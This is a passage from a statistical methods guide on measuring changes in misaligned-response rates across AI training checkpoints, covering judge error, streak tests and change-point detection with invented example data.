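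All of this applies to claims about new questions. For a claim about only the eight questions in the example, differences between questions are not a source of error, so the standard error falls to 1.0 point. NIST likewise finds that the simple formula gives intervals that are too wide for performance on a fixed benchmark. The full NIST report, *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026), uses a statistical model that estimates each question's difficulty and each language model's ability. This method often gives narrower intervals for new questions but requires more assumptions. Neither kind of interval accounts for how results would vary in a new training run with a different seed.

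### Comparing two checkpoints question by question

A question that provokes a lot of misbehavior at one checkpoint will usually do so at the next. If the evaluator subtracts the two rates for each question and averages the differences, most of this shared variation cancels. In Miller's notation, pairing the results this way reduces the variance of the average difference by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where x_A and x_B are the two models' expected scores on a question and n is the number of questions.

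In the invented run, misaligned responses rose from 16 (4%) to 28 (7%) between two checkpoints. The table shows two ways this could have happened, with 50 responses to each question at each checkpoint.

| Question | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier checkpoint | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 7 | 16 |
| Later checkpoint, broad rise | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 5 | 0 | 7 | 12 | 28 |
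| Later checkpoint, narrow rise | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 19 | 28 |

In the broad rise, the eight differences average 1.5 responses, or 3 percentage points. Their standard deviation is 2.3 responses, so the standard error of the average is 2.3/√8 = 0.82 responses, or 1.6 points. Treating the two sets of questions as unrelated would give a standard error of 3.4 points. Pairing cuts the standard error by about half, but the rise is still only 1.8 standard errors, and a test based on eight differences requires about 2.4. Nearly all of the error that remains comes from sampling responses, so collecting more responses to the same questions would make the comparison much more precise, though it would barely improve the estimate of the rate on new questions.

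The standard error of the narrow rise is 3 points, as large as the rise. The rate on question 8 went from 14% to 38%, which is fairly strong evidence of a change on that question but not on the others. A test that pools the responses and compares 16 out of 400 with 28 out of 400 gives the same result in both cases.

Wang shows how much pairing can matter. Two training runs started from the same checkpoint, and one then scored higher than the other on 500 programming tasks at every step. An unpaired analysis could not distinguish the difference from noise. Pairing the tasks put the difference at 1.7 standard errors from zero, and averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints raised this to 3.5. However, averaging over checkpoints also makes it harder to tell at which step a jump within one run occurred.

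Paired comparisons still need enough questions. Bowyer and colleagues found in simulations that standard paired confidence intervals were also too narrow for small question sets. They recommend a Bayesian interval that models the correlation between the two sets of results.

### Errors by the judge

A judge can miss misaligned responses and flag acceptable ones. Its sensitivity is the share of truly misaligned responses that it flags, and its specificity is the share of acceptable responses that it correctly leaves unflagged. The rate it reports is, on average,

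observed rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity).

If the true rate is 1% and the judge has a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 98%, the observed rate is 0.01 × 0.90 + 0.99 × 0.02 = 0.0288, or about 2.9%. More than two thirds of the flagged responses are acceptable. For this judge, false alarms and missed cases balance at a true rate of about 17%. Above that, missed cases outnumber false alarms, so the observed rate is too low.

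If these two error rates stay the same between checkpoints, they can't create a shift, but they can make a real one look smaller. If the true rate doubles from 1% to 2%, the observed rate rises from 2.9% to 3.8%, an increase of less than a third.

Solving the equation for the true rate gives a correction that Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published for medical tests in 1978:

true rate = (observed rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1).

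Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, apply this correction to language model judges. They estimate sensitivity and specificity from responses that humans have also labeled, and include the uncertainty of those estimates in the confidence interval. For rare behaviors, that uncertainty can be larger than the rate. If the 98% specificity was estimated from 100 acceptable responses, their formula gives the corrected rate of 1% a standard error of about 1.6 points, even with unlimited responses from the model under test. Reducing this to 0.3 points would take about 2,800 labeled acceptable responses. Labeling more misaligned responses would hardly help, because almost all of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate.

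### False shifts from a changed judge or prompt

If the example judge's specificity falls from 98% to 95%, the observed rate rises from 2.9% to 5.9% even though the model hasn't changed. An evaluator who still assumed the old specificity would conclude that the true rate had risen from 1% to 4.4%.

Rewording the judge's instructions can have a larger effect. Zhang (2026), in *How Sensitive Are Safety Benchmarks to Judge Configuration Choices?*, collected one response from each of six models to each of 400 harmful requests, then had one judge model label them all under 12 versions of its instructions, which shared the same definition of harm. DeepSeek V3's measured harmful rate ranged from 13.3% to 37.5%. Versions that differed only in surface wording moved it by up to 20 percentage points. GPT-4.1's rate moved by only 2 points.

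Zhang had no human labels, so the experiment doesn't show which version was most accurate. The rate varied by 40 points between versions for copyright requests, but by less than 6 points in every other category. Borderline content probably explains much of the sensitivity, as it does in Larsen's results.

The choice of judge model also affects the measured rate. Messing (2026), in *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, analyzed 141 responses from a safety benchmark with three judges and several prompt wordings. Differences between the judges' average verdicts accounted for 44% of the variance in the overall score, and prompt wording by itself for less than 0.5%. Another 12% came from wordings that affected different judges differently. A study with one judge can't separate that effect from the effect of wording itself, which could explain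 the apparent conflict with Zhang's result. Scoring more responses does not reduce the error from the choice of judge. This error matters most for claims about a model's absolute rate, since much of it cancels when one judge scores both checkpoints.

It is easy to change judges by accident during a long training run. *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift* (2026) replaced one version of Mistral-Small with a newer one as the judge of a set of proposals, keeping the same prompts and score threshold. Of the proposals that had ranked in the top 30%, 59% dropped out of that group, and the new judge gave 93% of all proposals the same score. A judge can also change without the evaluator's knowledge. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a study of bias in compressed models, a Gemini judge labeled the same answers differently a day later. The researchers then pinned the judge's version and rescored the affected comparisons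 in a single batch. The equivalent for a training run is to store every response and have one fixed judge label all checkpoints together.

Kaplan argues that a judge's biases cancel in a comparison if they are the same before and after the change. Using the same judge doesn't guarantee that they are, because the responses may change in ways that affect its accuracy. Vishnubhotla, Dawkins and colleagues (2026), in *Safety Measurements for Fine-tuned LLMs Should be Grounded in Capability*, fine-tuned a small Qwen model on multiple-choice science questions. The model began to answer harmful requests with single letters too, and the judge, Llama Guard, flagged many of these meaningless answers as unsafe. At the checkpoint that did best on the science questions, the measured harmful rate was 49%, up from 27% before fine-tuning.

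In another experiment by Vishnubhotla and colleagues, a small Llama model often became safer over five passes through the training data according to Llama Guard, while it complied with more of the harmful requests according to a second judge. The two judges measure different things, since a response can engage with a request without being harmful. The researchers recommend always checking whether responses are still coherent when measuring safety. To test directly whether a judge's errors have changed, people can label a sample of flagged and unflagged responses from both checkpoints without knowing which checkpoint produced them.

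## Testing a series of checkpoints for streaks

In a series of checkpoints, the high rates often seem to bunch together. A streak test checks whether they bunch more than they would in a random order. The test needs a yes-or-no mark for each checkpoint, so the evaluator first flags those with rates above some threshold.

The counts below come from a second invented training run, again with 400 responses at each of 20 checkpoints. An F flags each checkpoint with more than 20 misaligned responses, a rate above 5%.

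| Checkpoints | Misaligned responses out of 400 | Flags |
|---|---|---|
| 1–5 | 12, 11, 17, 14, 18 | – – – – – |
| 6–10 | 22, 19, 13, 16, 19 | F – – – – |
| 11–15 | 23, 26, 21, 25, 22 | F F F F F |
| 16–20 | 17, 23, 28, 29, 25 | – F F F F |

### The runs test

The oldest streak test, the runs test, counts unbroken groups of equal marks. Statisticians call such a group a run, which is unrelated to a training run. A group can be a single checkpoint. This series has six groups: five non-flags, one flag, four non-flags, five flags, one non-flag and four flags.

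If n₁ of n checkpoints have flags and n₀ do not, a random order contains on average 1 + 2n₁n₀/n groups, which is 11 here. Fewer groups than that means that flags cluster, and more means that they alternate. A blog post, *python statistics non parametric runs* (2010), gives the exact probabilities. Writing C(a, b) for the number of ways to choose b things from a, the chance of an even number of groups, 2j, is

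2 × C(n₁ − 1, j − 1) × C(n₀ − 1, j − 1) / C(n, n₁).

For an odd number, 2j + 1, the numerator becomes C(n₁ − 1, j) × C(n₀ − 1, j − 1) + C(n₁ − 1, j − 1) × C(n₀ − 1, j). Ten flags can fall among 20 checkpoints in 184,756 ways, and 3,422 of those have six groups or fewer, so the p-value is 1.9%. Many programs instead use a bell-curve approximation, which Minitab's *Methods and formulas for Runs Test* describes as quite good with at least 10 values on each side of the threshold. A training run with 20 checkpoints and only a few flags needs the exact formula.

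The result depends on the threshold. With the 6% threshold that Nghiem and colleagues used for their labels, the same series has five flags. It still has six groups, but a random order would now average 8.5, and the p-value rises to 11%. An evaluator who tries several thresholds and reports the best one will get too many false alarms.

A low p-value also doesn't show what kind of order the series has. A manual page from the University of Oslo lists three possibilities: autocorrelation (neighboring values resemble each other), a trend, and periodic ups and downs.

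### The share flagged after a flag

The second candidate, the basketball statistic, is the flag rate among checkpoints right after k flags in a row minus the flag rate among checkpoints right after k non-flags in a row. In the example with k = 1, nine checkpoints follow a flag, and seven of them are flagged (78%). Ten follow a non-flag, and three of them are flagged (30%). The difference is +48 percentage points.

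Streak selection bias makes the expected difference negative in a random sequence, so zero is the wrong baseline. Miller and Sanjurjo prove that for k = 1 the expected difference is exactly −1/(n − 1), whatever the underlying rate, or −5.3 points for 20 checkpoints. The bias is much larger for longer streaks. The table gives the averages over all orders of 10 flags and 10 non-flags in which the share is defined.

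| Streak length k | Share flagged after k flags | Share flagged after k non-flags | Orders with no checkpoint after k flags |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 47% | 53% | none |
| 2 | 41% | 59% | 0.03% |
| 3 | 31% | 69% | 16% |

With streaks of three, a series in random order therefore shows an average difference of roughly −40 points. The statistic also uses very little data. In the example, only four checkpoints follow three flags in a row, and three of those are flagged.

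### The permutation test

As with the basketball data, a permutation test needs no correction, because the shuffled series have the same bias. The evaluator shuffles the 20 marks many times, and the p-value is the fraction of shuffles in which the difference is at least as large as in the real series. The shuffled differences average −5 points, so subtracting that average from the observed 48 gives a corrected estimate of 53 points.

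Ritzwoller and Romano prove that any test with exactly the intended false alarm rate on random yes-or-no sequences, whatever the probability of a yes, must be a permutation test.

For the example with k = 1, the same 3,422 orders produce a difference of 48 points or more, so the p-value is again 1.9%. The p-values agree because the runs test, the correlation between neighbors and the k = 1 comparison are all roughly the same test, as Miller and Sanjurjo note. An evaluator who gets a significant result from all three therefore has only one piece of evidence.

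The best choice of k depends on how many flags in a row it takes to change the odds for the next checkpoint. In Ritzwoller and Romano's calculations, if a single flag changes the odds, a test with k = 3 needs four times as much data as one with k = 1. If the odds change only after three flags, the test with k = 1 needs four times as much data as the one with k = 3.

Even the best choice has little power on one run. By their formula for k = 1, 80% power requires about (2.49/d)² checkpoints in total, where d is the true difference between the two shares. With 20 checkpoints, d must be about 56 points, for example 78% after a flag and 22% after a non-flag. Detecting a 20-point difference takes about 155 checkpoints.

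### Why checkpoints are not exchangeable

A permutation test is exact only if the results are exchangeable, meaning every order is equally likely under the null hypothesis. Checkpoint results fail this condition for reasons unrelated to misbehavior, unlike shots by a player whose ability never changes.

Each checkpoint starts from the weights of the one before, so if one has an unusually high true rate, the next probably does too. Training is also supposed to change the model. If refusals rise steadily during a run, as its developers intended, the non-flags will cluster at the beginning and the flags at the end, and a streak test will strongly reject random order.

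Reusing the same questions at every checkpoint makes deviations in the average more persistent. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* (2026) describes errors that persist from checkpoint to checkpoint when a language model chooses between grammatical and ungrammatical sentences. In a test with eight questions, if the rate on one of them goes from zero to 40% and stays there for six checkpoints, the average rises by 5 points for all six. This looks like a streak in the model's general behavior but comes from one question. *Olmo 3* reports swings between mostly one answer and mostly the other on tests with two possible answers. Such swings could have the same effect on many questions at once.

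Uneven spacing between checkpoints is another problem, because a streak test ignores it. The grammar study has checkpoints at steps 100, 350 and 1,250, and then at growing intervals up to step 30,800. A streak of three checkpoints therefore covers 1,150 steps at the start of that run and far more near the end.

The runs test works well when the order of results is normally random. In Penn State's *Test for Randomness*, an inspector weighs 16 paint cans from one production line and marks each as above or below the median. The marks form seven groups, where nine would be expected. If the line works properly, the order should be random, so a significant result would be a reason to look for a fault. In a training run, the evaluator already knows that the order isn't random, so a significant result mostly shows that there were enough checkpoints to detect this.

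A permutation test can also give too many false alarms when neighboring values have zero correlation but are still related, for instance because large fluctuations come close together. Romano and Tirlea (2020), in *Permutation Testing for Dependence in Time Series*, simulated such series and used shuffling to test whether the correlation was zero, with an intended false alarm rate of 5%. In series of 20 values, the actual rate was between 6% and 17%, depending on the kind of series. In series of 1,000, it was between 12% and 34%, so more data made the problem worse.

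To fix this, they divide the correlation by an estimate of its standard error, both in the real series and in every shuffled one. This brought the false alarm rate for series of 20 to between 2% and 7%. But their proof assumes the series is stationary, meaning its statistical behavior stays the same throughout, and training is meant to change the model.

### Removing the trend first

The most direct fix is to fit a smooth trend and test the residuals. In the example, the best-fitting straight line rises from 13.3 misaligned responses at the first checkpoint to 26.7 at the last, or about 0.7 per checkpoint. With sampling noise alone, the slope's standard error would be about 0.17, so the slope is about four standard errors from zero.

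The evaluator now marks each checkpoint as above or below the line. Nine are above and eleven below, in this order:

– – + – + + + – – – + + – + – – – + + –

These marks form 11 groups, compared with an average of 10.9 for a random order. The p-value goes from 1.9% to 61%. The apparent streaks in the original flags came from the gradual rise, and nothing suggests that high rates also cluster around that trend.

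This repair depends on the choice of trend. If the true curve bends, a straight line leaves long stretches above and below it, which the test will report as streaks. A very flexible curve follows every temporary rise and so removes the streaks that the evaluator wanted to find. The example also fits a different story almost as well. The first ten checkpoints average 16.1 misaligned responses and the last ten 23.9, and a single jump between them leaves only slightly more scatter than the line does. A streak test can't separate the two explanations, which is a job for change-point tests. (Fitting a line also makes the remaining values slightly dependent on one another, a small effect with 20 checkpoints and a straight line.)

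A trend test is better than a streak test for checking whether the rate rises at all. Ordinary shuffling also fails for trend tests when neighboring checkpoints resemble each other. *Least Squares-Based Permutation Tests in Time Series* (2024) develops a shuffling test for a steady rise or fall that remains approximately valid under such dependence. It requires the dependence to fade as checkpoints get further apart and the series to be long, so twenty checkpoints may be too few.

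### Testing the rates instead of flags

Flags discard information about how far each checkpoint is from the threshold. Checkpoint 13 had 21 misaligned responses and checkpoint 19 had 29, yet both get the same flag, while checkpoint 10, with 19, is not flagged. If the rates follow a bell curve and the threshold is their median, a correlation of 0.5 between neighboring rates shrinks to 0.33 between neighboring flags, and detecting it takes roughly twice as many checkpoints.

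The evaluator can instead shuffle the rates and use the correlation between neighbors as the test statistic. In the example, this correlation is 0.61 for the original rates and 0.20 after subtracting the trend line. Shuffling 20 unrelated values typically produces correlations within about 0.2 of zero, so there may be mild persistence, but a correlation of 0.20 is too small to establish it. Using rates avoids the choice of a threshold, but the evaluator still has to subtract the trend first, because checkpoints with a trend aren't exchangeable.

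Heineman and colleagues handle the trend differently when they measure how much a score fluctuates over a whole run. They add up the sizes of the changes between neighboring checkpoints, subtract the net improvement from start to finish, and divide by the number of checkpoints. A score that only rises gets a value of zero, however uneven the rise. This method needs no assumption about the shape of the rise, but it doesn't test whether high values cluster.

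### Shuffling in blocks

Another repair is to cut the series into blocks of neighboring checkpoints and shuffle only within each block. Slow changes between blocks then appear in every shuffled series, so they can't produce a significant result.

Shuffling within blocks of five, as in the rows of the first table, allows only 25 orders in the example. The first block contains only non-flags and the third only flags, so shuffling doesn't change them. The second has one flag and the fourth has one non-flag, each of which can go in five places. None of the 25 orders has more than the six groups in the real series, so the p-value for clustering is 100%. The lowest p-value this test could have produced is 1 in 25, or 4%. Using rates instead of flags gives 207 million orders, but a steep trend inside a block can still cause a false alarm.

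Shuffling whole blocks of checkpoints keeps the resemblance between neighbors inside each block, so it tests for patterns that last longer than a block, such as a trend. A single run of 20 checkpoints split into four blocks has only 24 possible orders, so the test can barely reach the 5% level. Shorter blocks give more orders but preserve less of the dependence between neighbors. Ritzwoller and Romano mention related methods that resample blocks to get confidence intervals, which also require a stationary series.

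### Combining several runs

One run has too little data for most streak tests, but several runs with different seeds can have enough. Ritzwoller and Romano calculate the difference in each series, average the differences, and compare that average with the averages they get after shuffling each series separately. Shuffling each training run separately keeps an evaluator from mistaking a run with a high overall rate for a streaky one, as can happen when all the checkpoints are pooled. Detecting a 20-point difference takes about 155 checkpoints, which eight runs of 20 checkpoints each would provide.

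Combining runs doesn't fix the problem caused by the trend. If training raises the rate in the same way for every seed, each run shows the same false streaks, and combining ten runs makes the false result look as if it has ten times as much evidence.

Several seeds allow a better shuffle, provided that all runs saved checkpoints at the same steps. At each step, the evaluator randomly reassigns the measured rates among the runs. Each rate stays at its original step, so every shuffled data set has the same average curve as the real one, whatever its shape. If the runs differ only by noise that is independent from one checkpoint to the next, all reassignments are equally likely and the test is exact. Two runs with 20 checkpoints each already allow about a million reassignments.

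A significant result from this test means that when a run departs from the average curve, it tends to stay away for more than one checkpoint. Some persistence is likely in any run because weights carry over from one checkpoint to the next. The length of the departures is more informative than the p-value because it shows how far apart two checkpoints must be to count as nearly independent observations.

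### Data that suit streak tests better

Streak tests are more useful where the model stays fixed. If an evaluator samples 400 responses from one checkpoint, with the questions in random order, the responses should be exchangeable. A cluster of misaligned responses then suggests a fault in the measurement, such as a judge that changed partway through. With 400 responses, the bias for k = 1 is only a quarter of a percentage point. The main limitation is low rates of misalignment. If 20 of the 400 responses are misaligned, only about one pair of them should be adjacent by chance, so four such pairs would be surprising. The questions must be in random order because 50 consecutive responses to one provocative question would form a cluster even without a measurement fault.

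The last part of a long pre-training run is an intermediate case. Heineman and colleagues assume that the scores of late checkpoints are independent when they calculate how many checkpoints they need to estimate the noise, and they report that their data fit this assumption. An evaluator can check the assumption for a particular behavior with a streak test. This is one of the few uses of the test where finding no streaks is the interesting result.

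Reinforcement learning is closer to basketball. Many training programs collect a batch of episodes, each one attempt at a task, before they update the weights. All episodes in a batch come from the same model, so the evaluator can shuffle episodes within each batch and combine the results. Changes in the model between batches then don't affect the test. If the tasks are in random order and each episode starts afresh, there should be no more streaks than chance would produce. If the model keeps notes or memory from one episode to the next, the test checks whether misbehaving once makes the same model more likely to misbehave on its next attempt, which is the original hot hand question.

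## Testing for a jump when its position is not known in advance

In the second invented run, a gradual rise and a single jump fit the counts about equally well. An evaluator who suspects a jump usually finds its position by looking at the data, so the test has to account for that search. Even then, the test can give a positive result for a gradual rise, so the evaluator needs separate evidence that the change was abrupt.

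### Why the largest step misleads

If an evaluator tests all 19 steps between neighboring checkpoints at the 5% level and the true rate never changes, the chance of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95¹⁹, or 62%, if the tests were independent. Neighboring steps share a checkpoint, so the tests are correlated and the chance is about 57%.

With 400 responses per checkpoint and a constant rate of 5%, the count of misaligned responses has a standard deviation of 4.4, and the difference between neighboring checkpoints has a standard deviation of 6.2. The largest of the 19 steps then averages about 13 responses, or a little over 3 percentage points. In the first invented run, the count rose by 12, from 16 to 28. That step is almost significant on its own, but about two in three runs with a constant rate contain a step at least as large, up or down. To keep false alarms to 5% of runs, the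 evaluator would have to require a step of 19 responses, or nearly 5 points.

Picking the largest step also exaggerates its size, because luck helps to make a step the largest. Sampling new responses from the same two checkpoints gives an estimate without this bias.

### Taking the maximum over all positions

Comparing two neighboring checkpoints leaves out the other 18. If the rate really moved to a new level, averaging all the checkpoints before the jump and all those after it shows the change much more clearly. In the second invented run, for example, the two halves average 16.1 and 23.9 misaligned responses.

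For a jump after checkpoint k in a series of n, the usual test statistic is

F(k) = (SSE₀ − SSE(k)) / (SSE(k)/(n − 2)),

where SSE₀ is the sum of squared deviations from one overall average, and SSE(k) is the same sum with separate averages before and after the jump. For k = 10, the sums are 528 and 224, so F is 24.5. When the position is unknown, the test has five steps:

1. Calculate F(k) at every eligible position. Hansen (2012), in *Structural Breaks*, recommends leaving out the first and last 15% of the series, where one of the averages would rest on too few points.
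2. Keep the largest value, called sup-F.
3. Create many series without a jump, by shuffling the 20 rates or by simulating counts from a constant rate.
4. Search every position in each of these series and keep its largest F.
5. Take as the p-value the share of these maxima that are at least as large as the real one.

Step 4 corrects for the search because the series without a jump are searched in the same way, which raises their largest F too. Donald Andrews worked out the thresholds for long series in 1993, and *Tests for Parameter Instability and Structural Change with Unknown Change Point* (Andrews, 2003) gives more accurate ones. For a change in one average, the 5% threshold is 3.79 if the evaluator tests only the midpoint and 8.68 if the evaluator searches the middle 70% of the series.

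These thresholds can mislead in short series. In Hansen's example, a seven-parameter model of US economic growth, the standard p-value for a break was 0.008, but simulating the null distribution gave 0.106. In the invented run, though, no more than about one shuffle in 500 should produce an F of 24.5, so chance variation around a constant rate is a poor explanation.

*Changepoint Detection As Model Selection* (Grantham, Clarke and Shi, 2026) describes a related test called CUSUM (cumulative sum). For each k, it adds up the first k values and subtracts k times the overall average. The test statistic is the largest of these differences, ignoring sign, divided by the standard deviation times √n, where n is the number of values. Without a jump, this statistic exceeds 1.36 in 5% of long series. In the example it is 39/(5.27 × √20) = 1.65, which gives a p-value of about 1%.

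Unlike a plain difference between averages, both statistics account for the noise in short segments. In the example, the plain difference is largest after checkpoint 2, at 9.4 responses, although the first average then rests on only two checkpoints. *How Large Language Models Get Stuck* uses the plain difference to date when a model starts to distinguish grammatical from ungrammatical sentences. For nine kinds of grammar that the model learned late, this method puts the change at step 20,367 on average, while a second method puts it at step 6,994.

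Even a good method locates a jump only roughly. US economic growth became steadier around 1983, and Hansen dates the change with two standard methods. One gives a 90% interval of half a year and the other an interval of 13 years. For the invented run, the method with the narrower interval gives a 95% interval of about two checkpoints on either side of checkpoint 10, assuming there was a jump at all.

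The table shows roughly how large a rise from 5% must be for each comparison to detect it with 80% power, if the only noise comes from sampling independent responses.

| Comparison | Smallest detectable rise |
|---|---|
| All checkpoints, jump in the middle, position known | 1.4 points |
| All checkpoints, jump in the middle, position unknown | 1.9 points |
| All checkpoints, jump after checkpoint 17, position unknown | 2.6 points |
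| Two neighboring checkpoints chosen in advance | 4.3 points |
| Largest of the 19 neighboring steps | 5.9 points |

Searching for the position reduces statistical power somewhat, but using all the checkpoints increases it far more. Jumps near the end are harder to detect, which is a problem because developers usually release a late checkpoint. The simplest remedy is to sample more responses from the last few checkpoints.

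### When neighboring errors are correlated

Basic sup-F and CUSUM tests assume that errors are independent from one checkpoint to the next. If they aren't, a temporary departure from the average lasts for several checkpoints and looks like a new level. In a long series, a CUSUM test with a nominal 5% false alarm rate has an actual rate of about 17% when the correlation between neighbors is 0.2, and 57% when it is 0.5.

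The usual correction replaces the ordinary variance with one that includes the correlations. *Structural Breaks in Time Series* (Casini and Perron, 2018) warns that corrected tests can still give the wrong false alarm rate when correlation is strong, and suggests simulating the threshold instead. *Testing Parameter Stability* (O'Reilly and Whelan, 2005) reports good results from one such simulation method for series with strong persistence or changing variance. Behavior rates often have both. Their variance changes with the rate, since a rate near 1% has much less sampling noise than a rate near 10%.

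The correlation between neighboring values is hard to estimate. A real jump makes neighboring values resemble each other, so an estimate from the raw series is too high. If the evaluator subtracts a fitted jump first, the estimate tends to be too low, and *A sequential method of detecting abrupt changes in the correlation coefficient* (2015) points out that this bias grows as the series gets shorter. The estimate used can determine whether a jump is significant. Grantham and colleagues discuss an apparent surge in global warming after the well-established change around 1974. With a correlation of about 0.53 in the model, the surge is no longer significant and would have to be at least 55% larger to be detectable.

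Training can also move the true rate a little at every checkpoint. *Detecting Abrupt Changes in the Presence of Local Fluctuations and Autocorrelated Noise* (Romano, Rigaill and colleagues, 2020) models this drift as a random walk, treats the noise as correlated over time, and looks for jumps too large to come from either. This model fits a training run well, but the method has to estimate the drift and the correlation from the data. The paper's main example has about 4,000 measurements, and twenty checkpoints are too few to estimate both reliably.

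### More than one jump

A test for a single jump can miss a rate that rises for a few checkpoints and then returns to its old level, because no single split separates the high values from the low ones. Casini and Perron recommend a "double maximum" test, which takes the largest statistic over all jump positions and over different numbers of jumps, usually up to five. Its threshold accounts for searching over both, and some versions handle correlated errors.

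Another approach fits models with different numbers of jumps and penalizes the more complicated ones. A common penalty comes from the Bayesian information criterion (BIC), which for independent errors is

BIC = n × ln(SSE/n) + (number of parameters) × ln(n).

We then choose the model with the lowest value. Li (2026), in *How Short Is Too Short?*, tested a BIC method on simulated series with one jump. With 20 points, it found the right number of jumps less than 80% of the time, even when the jump was five times the noise. Li describes the method as conservative, meaning that it tends to miss jumps. But missed jumps can't explain these wrong counts, since fitting a jump of this size lowers the first term by about 40 and adds only 6 to the penalty. More likely, the method added jumps that weren't there. Li recommends checking the result with a permutation test, which is sensible but doesn't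 solve the problem of correlated errors.

Bayesian methods start with a probability for each possible position and update it with the data. If all positions in the invented run are equally likely beforehand and the errors are independent, the probability that the jump came right after checkpoint 10 is about 45%, compared with 28% for checkpoint 9 and 9% for checkpoint 11. These figures assume exactly one jump, so an evaluator who isn't sure of that must also give prior probabilities to no jump and to a gradual rise. The prior can also include outside information. *Changepoint Detection* (Shi, Beaulieu and colleagues, 2021) mentions climate researchers who base it on records of changes at weather stations. For a training run, the equivalent would be a log of changes to the data or the learning rate.

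### A change is not necessarily abrupt

A significant sup-F result shows that the rate was not constant. The online textbook chapter *Nonstationarity II* notes that the test also rejects constancy when the change is slow. To claim that the change was abrupt, the evaluator has to compare a jump with gradual alternatives.

| Shape fitted to the invented run | Parameters | Remaining squared deviations |
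|---|---|---|
| Constant | 1 | 528 |
| Straight line (ramp) | 2 | 196 |
| One jump (step) | 3, including its position | 224 |
| S-curve | 4 | just under 196 |

An S-curve can be as steep as a step or almost as straight as a ramp, so it nearly always fits at least as well as either. Here the best S-curve is almost straight, and its two extra parameters barely improve the fit. BIC is 51.6 for the line and 57.3 for the jump. If the line and the jump were the only possibilities and equally likely beforehand, the line would have a probability of about 94%.

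The evaluator can also test whether adding a jump to a straight line improves the fit. The best such jump, a drop after checkpoint 14, has an F of only 2.0, far below any usual threshold. Adding a slope to the model with one jump gives a slightly higher F (3.6, p = 8%). The data therefore favor a gradual rise but don't rule out a jump.

BIC can favor false jumps when the model is allowed several. A model with four levels, with jumps after checkpoints 2, 10 and 17, reduces the sum of squared deviations to 120. If the penalty counts only the four levels, this model's BIC is 47.9, which is lower, and therefore better, than the straight line's. Counting the three jump positions as well raises it to 56.9, which is worse than the line's. Even counting all the parameters does not always lead to the correct model. Shi and colleagues simulated 500 temperature series with a weak steady trend and used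 BIC to choose between trends and jumps in the average. This selected the correct model for only 18% of the series.

For the invented run, the straight-line model predicts a rise of 0.2 percentage points between checkpoints 10 and 11, while the jump model predicts a rise of 2 points. Sampling about 2,400 new responses from each of the two checkpoints would distinguish these predictions with 80% power. Testing a few more checkpoints on each side would guard against mistaking a temporary fluctuation for a lasting jump.

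A jump can also come from the measurement. The *Guidance note on best statistical practices for TOAR analyses* (2023) tells ozone researchers to check that an apparent change does not come from new instruments. Shi and colleagues suggest subtracting the records of different weather stations from one another, since a fault at one station will remain in the differences. An evaluator can do something similar by having the judge rescore a fixed set of old responses at every checkpoint. If the measured rate for those old responses also jumps, the judge has changed.

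### Checkpoint spacing and logarithmic axes

An evaluator can't locate a change more precisely than the spacing between saved checkpoints. *Overtrained, Not Misaligned* (2026), a study of models fine-tuned to write insecure code, uses checkpoints saved every 5 steps in 40-step runs. A rate that jumps in a single step can give the same data as one that climbs over 5 steps, so "abrupt" can only mean "within an eighth of the run".

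*Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of research on models' internal workings, argues that tests of intermediate checkpoints give limited assurance about the final model if a dangerous ability can appear after a little more training. That assurance depends on how much training separates the last test from the final model. Developers can save many checkpoints, test a few, and then test more of them near a suspected jump.

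The choice of axis can make the same change look sudden or gradual. According to *Crosscoding Through Time* (2025), Pythia-1B's accuracy on a grammar test rose from about 50% to above 90% between 128 million and 4 billion tokens of training text. On a linear axis, that rise takes up 1.4% of the 286-billion-token run and looks vertical. On a logarithmic axis starting at 128 million tokens, it takes up 45% and looks gradual. The logarithmic axis makes late changes look more sudden, since a steady rise over the second half of the run takes up only 9% of the axis.

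Hong and Hong (2025), in *Evidence of Phase Transitions in Small Transformer-Based Language Models*, found early, abrupt changes in the words produced by a model with 3.6 million weights. The changes were visible on a linear time axis, and they take this as evidence that sudden changes are not merely an effect of logarithmic scaling. But a linear axis makes early changes look steeper than a logarithmic one does, and a single model this small is weak evidence in any case.

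The same distortion affects change-point tests that treat checkpoints as equally spaced. If the spacing grows during training, a rate that rises steadily with training steps seems to accelerate from one checkpoint to the next. A report is clearer if it gives the number of training steps the rate took to complete the middle 80% of its rise, with an error margin and the checkpoint spacing.

### Searching many behaviors and runs

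Correcting for the unknown position of a jump controls the false alarm rate only within a single series. A developer who tracks 30 behaviors in 5 runs has 150 series, so a test with a 5% false alarm rate per series will produce seven or eight false alarms on average if nothing changed.

One remedy controls the family-wise error rate, the chance of even one false alarm across all the tests. The Bonferroni correction does this by dividing 5% by the number of tests, which here gives each test a threshold of 0.033%. A permutation test needs at least 3,000 shuffles to produce a p-value that small. If the behaviors rise and fall together, the correction is stricter than necessary. The evaluator can instead shuffle the checkpoints in the same order for every behavior in a run and record the largest statistic across all behaviors and runs. This preserves the relations between behaviors but still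 requires the checkpoints to be exchangeable.

The other remedy controls the false discovery rate, the expected share of reported changes that are false. In the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, the evaluator sorts the p-values from smallest to largest and finds the largest rank i at which the p-value is at most i × q/m, where m is the number of tests and q is the tolerated share. The evaluator then reports the changes with the i smallest p-values. With 150 tests and q = 10%, an evaluator could report 12 changes if the twelfth-smallest p-value were at most 0.8%. On average, no more than about a tenth of the reported changes should be false, provided that the tests are independent or tend to err in the same direction.

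*Multiple Testing of Local Extrema for Detection of Change Points* (2015) applies this idea within one long series. The method smooths the series, treats each point where the smoothed curve is locally steepest as a candidate jump, and corrects for the number of candidates. With only 20 checkpoints, smoothing would leave few candidates to test.

False discovery control suits a first screening, after which the developer tests each candidate again. Family-wise control is more appropriate for a published claim about one behavior. Either way, the researcher must count every behavior, threshold and internal signal tried. *An Emergent Mirage* (2026) reports occasional sudden changes in two internal signals during harmful fine-tuning, but these changes did not reliably coincide with changes in behavior. A researcher who looked only at the cases where they did coincide could have mistaken them for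 evidence of a mechanism.

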